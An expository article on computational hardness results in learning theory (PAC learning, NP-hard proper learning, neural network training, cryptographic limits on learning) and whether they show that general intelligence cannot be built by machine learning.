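# Do computational hardness results for learning rule out general intelligence from machine learning?

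## What it means for learning to be computationally hard

Computational learning theory is the study of what machines can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time they need. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the field in 1984. Many of its theorems show that some algorithm can quickly find a good approximation to any rule of a given kind. Others, called hardness results, show that no efficient algorithm exists for a given learning problem, as long as some widely believed but unproven conjecture holds.

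Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across domains, though some writers also require that it behave like a human. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used a hardness result to argue that engineers cannot in practice build AGI by machine learning, however good their data and methods. They call the task "intrinsically computationally intractable". Judging their argument requires knowing what a learning problem is and what makes one intractable, and both terms have exact definitions.

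A learning problem is the task of using examples from some source to find a rule that predicts well on new examples from that source. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank records 20 yes/no facts about each borrower, and that the borrowers who repay are exactly those who meet every condition on a fixed list, such as "has a job, has no other loan, has never missed a payment". The bank does not know the list. It has only the records of its past borrowers, each with 20 answers and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The rule that its algorithm outputs is called a hypothesis, and a hypothesis is consistent if it matches the label of every past borrower.

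### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of computing steps grows with the size n of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Factoring an n-digit number into primes takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps by the fastest known method. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and intractable otherwise. By this definition, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, even though it is useless in practice. But Aaronson observes that polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable with the convention.

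P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku is easy to check even if the puzzle is large and hard to solve. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that some problems in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has published a proof. In late November 2026, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as a major unsolved one, while Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished AI results. Hardness results for learning depend on conjectures like P ≠ NP, and a proof that P = NP would undo many of those results.

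A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. Theorists prove hardness by reduction, an efficient procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B whose solution gives a solution to the original instance. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, theorists reduce a known hard problem to it, since a reduction in the other direction would not show that the new problem is hard.

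Learning algorithms work from random samples and often make random choices, so the relevant complexity classes allow for randomness. RP (randomised polynomial time) contains the yes/no problems for which some fast randomised algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. BPP allows errors in both directions, provided the probability of error stays below a fixed limit such as one third. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make that probability arbitrarily small. Hardness theorems for learning therefore usually assume that RP ≠ NP, or that BPP does not contain all of NP. Both assumptions are formally stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists believe them almost as widely.

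NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but NP-hardness does not establish which instances those are or how often they occur. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet a fast algorithm solves it when every clause of the formula contains only two variables or their negations. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys is not secure.

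### PAC learning

Valiant's definition of successful learning is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner knows a class of rules in advance, and the hidden target rule belongs to that class. In the bank's case, the class is all lists of conditions. The learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D and labeled by the target rule. It then outputs a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it disagrees with the target rule on a new example from D.

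The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error tolerated, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest tolerated chance that the learner's error exceeds ε. A class is PAC-learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every target in the class, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ, outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. Kanade's lecture notes, *Computational Learning Theory*, explain why neither parameter can be zero. Two rules may differ only on an input that almost never occurs, so a sample of reasonable size is unlikely to include it, and any sample may be unrepresentative. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time both grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of an example and the size of the target rule.

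A positive result is very strong because the learner must succeed on every distribution. The same requirement makes negative results easier to prove, since a single bad distribution is enough to defeat a learner. In the usual method, as Kanade describes it, the theorist takes an instance of an NP-complete problem and builds from it a finite set S of labelled examples, such that some rule of the required kind fits all of S exactly when the answer to the instance is "yes". The theorist designs the distribution for the proof by drawing examples evenly from S, and asks the learner for an error of at most 1/(2|S|), where |S| is the size of S. One mistake on S would mean an error of at least 1/|S|, twice the limit, so a learner that meets the limit has found a rule that fits the whole set. Checking the fit takes little time. A fast PAC learner would therefore yield a fast randomised algorithm for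 an NP-complete problem, and RP would equal NP.

### The cost of data and the cost of computation

How many examples does a learner need? If the class H of candidate rules is finite, and the learner always finds a hypothesis in H consistent with its examples, the following number is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To prove the bound, call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

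A list of conditions, which logicians call a conjunction, can require each of the bank's 20 facts to be "yes", require it to be "no", or leave it out. That makes about 3²⁰ possible lists, or 3.5 billion, so ln|H| is about 21.97. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Dividing the sum by ε = 0.05 gives 532, the number of past borrowers that is enough to pick out, with 99% confidence, a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. This number grows slowly because it depends on |H| only through its logarithm, which is in effect the number of bits needed to write a rule down. With 40 facts per borrower, there would be about 12 billion billion lists, and 971 examples would be enough.

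The bound applies once the learner has a consistent hypothesis, but it doesn't cover how hard one is to find. For conjunctions, finding one is easy. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions, "must be yes" and "must be no" for every fact, a list that no borrower could meet. It ignores the defaulters and, for each borrower who repaid, strikes out every condition that borrower violates. The remaining list therefore accepts every past borrower who repaid. It also still contains every condition on the true list, because every borrower who repaid satisfies those, so it rejects every defaulter. This takes about 20 checks per borrower, or about 10,600 for the whole sample, whereas trying the 3.5 billion possible lists one by one could take over a trillion.

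Suppose the rule can be any function of the 20 answers, not just a list of conditions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers, and a function may label each of them either way, so |H| is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. The same formula now gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible inputs. The formula only gives a sufficient number, so a large value does not by itself prove that learning is impossible. Here, though, every way of labelling the unseen inputs belongs to the class, so the seen ones carry no information about them, and the learner can only guess, however much computing power it has. If all inputs are equally likely and the labels are random, the learner must see about nine tenths of the inputs to reach 5% error. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, notes that the data required for this class grows exponentially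 with the number of variables.

Learning is computationally hard in the strict sense when the data are sufficient but the computation is not feasible. Mohri gives a standard example, rules that consist of a few conjunctions joined by "or", such as a bank's rule to accept anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. By the formula, about 1,411 examples are enough to identify a good rule when there are 20 facts. Yet unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules if it must state its answer in the same form. Aaronson concludes that induction cannot be merely a matter of seeing enough data, since finding a suitable generalisation may take immense computation.

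### Four ways for a task to be out of reach

Sceptical arguments about AI often conflate claims that need different evidence. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies these arguments using terms from the theory of computation.

The most sweeping claim is that no program can perform the task, however long it runs. Roger Penrose makes a claim of this type when he argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human mathematicians can see truths no computer could derive. Aaronson responds for the case of conversation by assuming that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, a generous limit, before one accepts the other as conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a person would give next. The table would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that holds such a conversation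 exists in the mathematical sense. Uncomputability therefore would not explain a machine's failure to converse like a person.

Every such program might still be hopelessly slow or large, as the table is, which would be a claim of intractability. Aaronson regards this claim as a coherent speculation without compelling evidence, and sees little hope of proving it when nobody can prove even P ≠ NP. Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged, is also about intractability. Guerzhoy classes it as a hedged claim ("may be intractable"), and separates hedged claims from definite ones because only definite claims need a proof.

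Other arguments concern what a particular kind of model can represent. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, and no such model can add two integers of arbitrary length. Critics such as Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", liken them to n-gram models. Guerzhoy interprets this comparison as a claim about what language models can represent.

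Finally, a suitable program may exist, run quickly and fit inside the model, but finding it may take more data or computing time than is feasible. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out that this could be true of human conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim this kind of difficulty. Their proof allows for the possibility that every human cognitive process is tractable to run, and they place the difficulty entirely in finding the program.

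The taxonomy has one more category, for arguments that producing language is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are ultimately about learnability, including some that look like claims about representation, such as Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematical results on neural networks suggest that a large enough network could encode a world model, so the question is whether training on text would produce one. Guerzhoy defines the learnability category only in terms of infeasible amounts of data, which is too narrow for the present dispute. As the rules joined by "or" show, a learner can have all the data it needs and still lack the time to use them.

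### The argument from hardness to infeasibility

Arguments from hardness results against AGI by machine learning have a common form:

1. A certain formal learning problem is intractable.
2. Building general intelligence by machine learning requires solving that problem.
3. Therefore building general intelligence by machine learning is infeasible.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, and van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem for it. Their conclusion is about practice. They grant that human-level AI is possible in principle, but hold that anything built within the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be much like a human mind.

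The dispute is mainly about premise 2, because no theorem connects the formal problem to the engineers' task. Van Rooij and colleagues argue for the connection by making the formal problem look easier than the real one. Their imaginary engineer has perfect data, can use any present or future learning method, and only needs to do slightly better than chance. They reason that if even this engineer must fail, real engineers face a harder task.

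Guerzhoy accepts that some rules are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, which theorists have known since Valiant. But he argues that the formal problem is harder than the real one, because the method in the proof must work for any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs a method that works for only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. The proof doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is an easy one.

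## Why fitting a chosen kind of rule to data can be NP-hard

The bank accepts anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. This rule is a three-term formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each list is a term, an AND of conditions, and the formula is the OR of the three terms. Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that these rules are hard to learn for an algorithm that must state its answer as three lists. The version of the proof below follows Servedio's (2025) sketch in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* and starts from a problem about colouring graphs.

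A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs. It is three-colourable if one can give every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph is three-colourable is NP-complete. The proof turns a graph into a set of labelled examples. Some three-term formula fits these examples if and only if the graph is three-colourable.

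### Turning a graph into examples

The vertices are numbered from 1 to n, and each example consists of n yes/no facts, x₁ to xₙ, written as a string of 1s and 0s. Each vertex gives one positive example, with a 0 at that vertex's position and 1s everywhere else. Each edge gives one negative example, with 0s at the positions of its two endpoints and 1s everywhere else.

A colouring gives a formula that fits the examples. The red term requires a 1 at every vertex that is not red, and the blue and green terms work the same way. The positive example of a red vertex has its only 0 at that vertex, where the red term does not require a 1, so the red term accepts it. The negative example of an edge has 0s at its two endpoints, which have different colours. At least one endpoint is not red, so the red term requires a 1 there and rejects the example. The blue and green terms reject it for the same reason.

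A three-term formula that fits all the examples also gives a colouring. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so we can give each vertex the colour of the first term that accepts its example. Suppose an edge joins two vertices i and j of the same colour, so that one term accepts both of their positive examples. That term cannot require a 1 at position j, because j's example has a 0 there, and it cannot require a 0, because i's example has a 1 there, so it ignores position j. But the negative example for the edge differs from i's positive example only at position j, so the term accepts it too, which contradicts the assumption that the formula fits. Hence no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

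A graph has four vertices, with an edge between every pair except 3 and 4. Vertex 1 is coloured red, vertex 2 blue, and vertices 3 and 4 green.

| Part of the graph | Example | Label | Term that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0111 | positive | red: x₂ and x₃ and x₄ |
| Vertex 2 | 1011 | positive | blue: x₁ and x₃ and x₄ |
| Vertex 3 | 1101 | positive | green: x₁ and x₂ |
| Vertex 4 | 1110 | positive | green: x₁ and x₂ |
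| Edge 1–2 | 0011 | negative | none |
| Edge 1–3 | 0101 | negative | none |
| Edge 1–4 | 0110 | negative | none |
| Edge 2–3 | 1001 | negative | none |
| Edge 2–4 | 1010 | negative | none |

Adding the missing edge between 3 and 4 produces the complete graph on four vertices and one more negative example, 1100, which the green term wrongly accepts. No other three terms can fit the data either. There are four positive examples, so some term must accept two of them, and since every pair of vertices now has an edge, that term also accepts a negative example. Four terms would be enough, just as four colours are enough to colour the graph.

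### From fitting to learning

A graph with n vertices and m edges gives n + m examples. The usual way to turn hardness of fitting into hardness of learning here is to put equal probability on each example, run a PAC learner with ε below 1/(n + m) (1/9 in the case above), and check whether its output fits every example.

If the graph is three-colourable, a fitting formula exists and the learner finds one with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is not, no such formula exists, so the check always fails. The procedure can therefore be wrong only when it answers "no", which RP allows, so the theorem holds as long as RP ≠ NP. Servedio notes that the condition uses RP instead of P only because the learner's examples are drawn at random.

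Pitt and Valiant's own reduction starts from a related problem called set splitting, which asks whether a set can be divided into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls wholly into one part. It shows that fitting rules with only two terms is NP-hard. They also showed that when the target has k terms, for any k of at least 4, the problem remains NP-hard even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms. Servedio's survey includes later, much stronger results. If RP ≠ NP, a learner that may use 100 terms cannot efficiently guarantee even 51% accuracy on rules with two terms.

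All these theorems concern the worst case over distributions. In the colouring proof, every borrower meets all but one or two of the conditions, and the pattern of exceptions encodes a hard graph, which no real bank's customers would do. Pitt and Valiant wrote that their proofs establish infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that learning might still be possible for natural families of distributions.

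### Changing the output format

The bank probably doesn't care whether its algorithm produces three lists, as long as it predicts well. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it must output a rule in the same format as the target, and improper if it may output any efficient program. Three-term DNF formulas are hard for a proper learner to learn but easy for an improper one.

The easy method rewrites the rules as three-literal CNF (conjunctive normal form) formulas. Such a formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of up to three conditions. To convert three lists into this form, we write one clause for every way of picking one condition from each list, joining the three conditions with "or". A borrower who fails all three lists fails at least one condition on each, and the clause made of those three conditions is false for that borrower. A borrower who meets every condition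 on one list satisfies every clause, because each clause contains a condition from that list. The formula therefore accepts exactly the same borrowers as the three lists.

After removing redundant clauses, the formula for the four-vertex graph becomes:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)

A CNF formula with one two-variable clause for each edge fits the examples from any graph. A positive example has only one 0, so it cannot violate a clause with two variables, while the negative example for an edge violates that edge's clause. A learner that outputs CNF can therefore fit the data whether or not the graph is three-colourable, so the reduction no longer works.

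A learner can find a CNF formula with the striking-out method for single lists alone, treating each possible clause as a condition. It starts with all the clauses and removes any that a positive example violates. With n facts there are at most (2n)³ clauses. For 20 facts this bound is 64,000, but it counts the same clause several times in different orders. Counting each set of three different facts once, with each fact either plain or negated, gives 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 clauses. Shorter clauses don't need to be included separately, since "a or b" is equivalent to "a or b or c" together with "a or b or not c".

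Using clauses requires more data. There are 2⁹¹²⁰ possible sets of clauses, so by the sample bound for consistent hypotheses, about 126,500 borrowers are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. For a learner that could find three fitting lists, 1,411 would be enough. But checking 9,120 clauses against 126,500 borrowers takes at most 1.2 billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

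Pitt and Valiant credit this observation to Ravi Boppana and draw a general lesson from it: "Often a change of representation can make a difficult learning task easy." But with k lists, the number of clauses grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of facts, so 100 facts and ten lists produce about 18 million billion clauses. Servedio reports that after four decades nobody has found a substantially better method for a fixed number of lists.

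Allowing a somewhat broader output format does not always make learning easier either. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) studies formulas built from AND and OR without negation. It proves that learning them takes more than polynomial time, even when the learner may output a negation-free circuit larger than any fixed power of the target formula's size. The proof assumes that satisfiability requires exponential time even for randomised algorithms. But the learner must still avoid negation, and an engineer has no reason to accept that restriction. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument does not depend on such a restriction, because their formal problem limits only the size of the program.

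### Training a fixed neural network

A neural network consists of nodes, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs some function of that sum. Training means choosing the weights. In *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, Judd (1988) studied the problem of deciding whether, for a given network and set of training examples, some choice of functions for the nodes makes the network produce the right output on every example. He called this the loading problem and proved it NP-complete, so no efficient method works for all networks and data sets unless P = NP.

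Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, lists several restrictions that do not remove the hardness. The problem remains NP-complete for networks with two layers and at most three inputs per node, and when the network only has to be right on 67% of the examples. It is NP-complete even with three examples, so the difficulty must lie largely in the network's wiring, which is part of the problem's input and which the learner may not change. Judd also found some restricted shallow networks that are easy to train.

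His proof left open whether the hardness requires large, irregular networks. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that it does not. Their network has n yes/no inputs, two hidden nodes that each receive every input, and one output node that receives only the hidden nodes' outputs. Each node outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

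Each hidden node divides the input space with a plane. Two planes create up to four regions, and the output node's value depends only on which region an example is in. Blum and Rivest reduced set splitting to the question of whether two planes can put all the positive examples, and no others, into one region. They place a positive example at the origin (all 0s) and, for each element of the set, add a negative example with a single 1 at that element's position. For each listed subset, they add a positive example with 1s at its elements' positions. For the set {1, 2, 3} with subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive ones are 000, 110 and 011.

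Each plane separates some negative examples from the origin, and these two groups are the two parts of the set. If one plane separated both 100 and 010 from the origin, it would also separate 110, since the weights add up, but 110 is a positive example. So no listed subset can lie entirely in one part. In the example, one plane has to separate 100 and 001 from the origin while the other separates 010. Six extra examples, using three extra inputs, rule out every other way the output node could combine the two planes.

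Blum and Rivest's theorem fixes the architecture and requires an exact fit, but it allows arbitrary examples, whose number grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Blum and Rivest point out that a different network or encoding might make the same data easy to fit. They found such an encoding for a variant of the network whose output node checks whether exactly one hidden node is active. If the learner adds the products of all pairs of inputs as new inputs, a single threshold node can fit any data that this three-node variant can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 20 original inputs, the single node needs a little over 200 inputs in total. As with the CNF formulas, the larger format makes the problem easier.

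Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that fitting two of them is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Froese and Hertrich showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is NP-hard even when each example has only two inputs. The best exact algorithm they cite takes on the order of 2ᵏnᵈᵏ steps for k units, n examples and d inputs. With ten units, 1,000 examples and two inputs, that is about 10⁶³ steps.

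### Why larger networks are easier to fit

Froese and Hertrich's theorem applies only when the network has fewer hidden units than there are training examples. With at least as many units as examples, a network can fit any labels exactly (provided identical inputs have identical labels), and the weights are easy to find. One method is to choose a direction along which all distinct inputs have different positions, sort the inputs along it, and give each one a ReLU that is zero at every earlier input and positive at its own. The output weights can then be set in order, each chosen so that the network fits the corresponding input's label. Each new unit is zero at all the earlier inputs, so adding it doesn't change the network's output on them.

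This construction fits random labels as easily as meaningful ones, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that reduces the training error. It could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, so the existence of a good solution does not explain why gradient descent usually finds one in a large network.

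The best-developed explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. In a very wide network with random initial weights, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. The network's output is almost a linear function of these small changes, so training behaves like linear regression, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad solution. For n training examples, the kernel is an n × n matrix whose entries measure how strongly a weight change that alters the output on one example also alters it on another. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue λ is well above zero, the training error shrinks exponentially. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if λ is close to zero, some combination of errors on the training examples is hard to change.

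Some of these proofs require enormous widths. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reviews guarantees that require a width on the order of n⁶/λ⁴ or n⁷, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ units per layer, far beyond any real network. Other guarantees require much less. One for shallow networks requires the square root of the number of weights to exceed the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would need about a million weights. The theory therefore proves that sufficiently large networks are easy to fit, but many of its bounds are too loose to explain why networks of practical size are also easy to fit.

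The linear approximation also leaves out much of what makes deep learning useful, because practical networks learn new features from their data, while a network in this regime hardly changes the features it computes. And zero training error does not guarantee a small error on new examples, because many weight settings fit the training data but give different outputs on other inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats whether training reaches a small training error and which fitting function it reaches as separate questions. Results on large networks settle only the first question, and only under their assumptions.

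Judd argued that a network that cannot memorise its data adequately cannot generalise adequately, so the hardness of memorising carries over to generalising. This is plausible for a fixed network and arbitrary data, but Honavar objected that Judd's analysis ignores regularities in the data, such as similar inputs having similar outputs, or images showing connected shapes instead of random dots. It also excludes methods that change the architecture during training. Froese and Hertrich also grant that extra assumptions about the data, or a freer choice of output, can often overcome hardness results for training. They add that an approximate fit is often enough in practice, but because the best error in their hard cases is zero, their proof also rules out approximations within any constant factor of the best error.

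### Linear separators and noisy labels

In the colouring proof, the hardness comes from the output format. Wrong labels can also make learning hard, even with a format that is easy to learn from correctly labelled data. A linear separator, or halfspace, gives each fact about a borrower a weight and accepts the borrower if the total exceeds a threshold. If some separator fits all the data, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. But real data rarely allow a perfect fit, and the learner then has to find a separator that does nearly as well as the best one, a task theorists call agnostic learning.

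*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to find a separator that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when a single list of conditions is right on a fraction 1 − ε. For example, even if a simple list matches 99% of the bank's records, finding a weighted score that matches 51% is NP-hard in the worst case. Always giving the more common answer matches at least half of them. Earlier proofs established the same limit for data that some separator nearly fits, and this one extends it to data that a much simpler rule nearly fits.

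The proof constructs positive and negative examples whose averages, correlations and other low-order statistics agree, so a separator that spreads its weight over many facts cannot distinguish them. Any separator that can must put much of its weight on a few facts, and those facts yield a partial solution to a known NP-hard problem.

The result depends on which labels are wrong and how the examples are distributed. If each label is flipped at random with the same probability, efficient algorithms can still learn separators. Feldman and colleagues' hard cases have errors in a pattern that an adversary might choose, so the learner cannot easily tell which examples to ignore. For certain families of distributions, however, polynomial-time algorithms can come within any fixed margin of the best separator's error whichever labels are wrong, according to *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014).

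The hardness here also depends on the output format, since Feldman and colleagues' learner must output a linear separator. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the hardness to learners that may use products of facts, with up to any fixed number of facts in each product. For learners that may output any efficient program, however, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports only hardness under cryptographic and average-case assumptions, not NP-hardness.

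A theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, cited by Cavalar and colleagues, explains why NP-hardness is difficult to prove without a restriction on the output. The theorem is about learning general circuits, which can represent any efficient program. If the usual kinds of reduction could prove that problem NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

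## Functions that no efficient learner can predict

The colouring proof and most other proofs so far do not apply to a learner that may output any efficient program, because the hardness they show comes from the format in which the learner must answer. To prove hardness for such a learner, theorists need a function that some fast program computes but that no fast program can predict from examples. Cryptographers already had such functions, since a cipher is useless if an eavesdropper can guess its output. Valiant observed in 1984 that secure cryptography makes learning hard.

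### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define it with an n-bit key u, an n-bit input x and a one-bit output f(u, x). Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly, but no efficient program without it can tell the function from a random one, whose output on each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is set by a separate coin toss.

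The formal definition uses a sealed box that contains either f with a random key or a truly random function. A tester, which can be any randomised polynomial-time program, chooses inputs, receives the outputs and answers 1 or 0. The family is pseudorandom if every tester answers 1 with almost the same probability in both cases. As n grows, the difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c.

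The existence of such functions is a conjecture, equivalent to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to construct a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. They can then use the generator to construct a pseudorandom function.

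As an artificial example, suppose the bank records 128 facts about each borrower and uses a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key to decide whom to accept. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, so by the sample bound for consistent hypotheses, 1,867 past borrowers are enough to identify a rule that is 95% accurate, with 99% confidence. But trying every key at a rate of a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years, and if the function is pseudorandom, no shortcut makes the search feasible as keys get longer.

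### Turning a learner into an attack

Goldberg and colleagues prove that even a slight ability to predict would break the function. Suppose an efficient learner sees labelled random inputs and then predicts the label of a new one correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n), where q is some polynomial. A tester can use this learner to find out what is in the box:

1. It submits random inputs to the box and gives them to the learner, with the box's outputs as labels.
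2. It picks one more random input and asks the learner for a prediction.
3. It submits that input to the box as well, and answers 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the learner's assumed accuracy applies, so the tester answers 1 with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n). If the box contains a truly random function, the output for an unseen input is a coin toss independent of the earlier outputs. The learner is right half the time, apart from a negligible chance that the test input repeats an earlier one. The two probabilities differ by about 1/q(n), which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. So no such learner exists if the function is pseudorandom.

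A hypothesis with 51% accuracy would be enough for a practical attack. Testing it on 100,000 new inputs distinguishes 51% accuracy from 50% with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in either direction.

This proof does not restrict what the learner may output. It shows average-case hardness, because the inputs are uniformly random, whereas in the colouring proof they encode a hard graph, and the learner fails on typical keys. The learner still fails if it can choose inputs and request their labels, because the tester can get those labels from the box.

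In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) shows that a model trained on the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator must be almost exactly uniform if it fits that output at least as well as the uniform distribution does. The result applies to models that assign probabilities to strings, as language models do. Fortnow measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ), the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from the true distribution D with a code designed for the model's distribution μ. He assumes that a circuit of polynomial size can compute the model's probabilities, and that every string of n bits gets a probability of at least 2^(−n^c) for some constant c.

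If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, encoding its output with the uniform distribution takes 999,872 more bits than the seed. A program that recovered the seed could save nearly all of those extra bits, but the best efficient model of Fortnow's type treats the string as a million coin tosses. Fortnow is optimistic about this, arguing that machine learning handles complex systems by representing whatever it cannot compute as chance, and can still model the rest.

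### Formulas, automata and small networks

Polynomial-size circuits can represent any efficient program, but Kearns and Valiant proved that several much simpler classes are also hard to learn: Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states) and constant-depth threshold circuits (networks of threshold gates like the nodes in Blum and Rivest's proof).

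Kearns and Valiant took their targets from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can make unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted text as the input and the original bit as the label. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, predicting the label of a new example then amounts to breaking the encryption. To make decryption simple enough for a formula to compute, Kearns and Valiant added repeated squares of the encrypted number to each example. Anyone can calculate these squares, and the key holder only has to multiply some of them together to decrypt. The targets are hard to learn if any one of these tasks is hard: breaking the RSA encryption scheme, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising squares modulo such a product.

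Some simpler circuits are easier to learn. Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, review algorithms that learn from uniformly random inputs and can also query chosen inputs. In this setting, DNF formulas are learnable in polynomial time, and constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates take slightly longer. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, constant-depth threshold circuits are not learnable even in subexponential time. Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has found a learning algorithm that substantially beats brute force for circuits with just two layers of threshold gates. Such an algorithm would also show that some explicit problem needs more than polynomially many of these gates, which nobody has proved.

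More recent theorems cover ReLU networks whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with each input number drawn independently from the standard bell curve. This distribution encodes nothing about the target, so all the difficulty lies in the network's weights. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved the first result of this kind in 2021, for networks with three hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the number of hidden layers to two, and Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, reduced it to one.

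| Result | Hidden layers | Labels | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | exact | local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | exact | learning with rounding is hard |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | small Gaussian noise | no fast quantum algorithm approximates shortest vectors in lattices |

A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from a fixed number of seed bits, so a small network can reproduce it. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same assumption and cites a concrete candidate that had withstood all known attacks.

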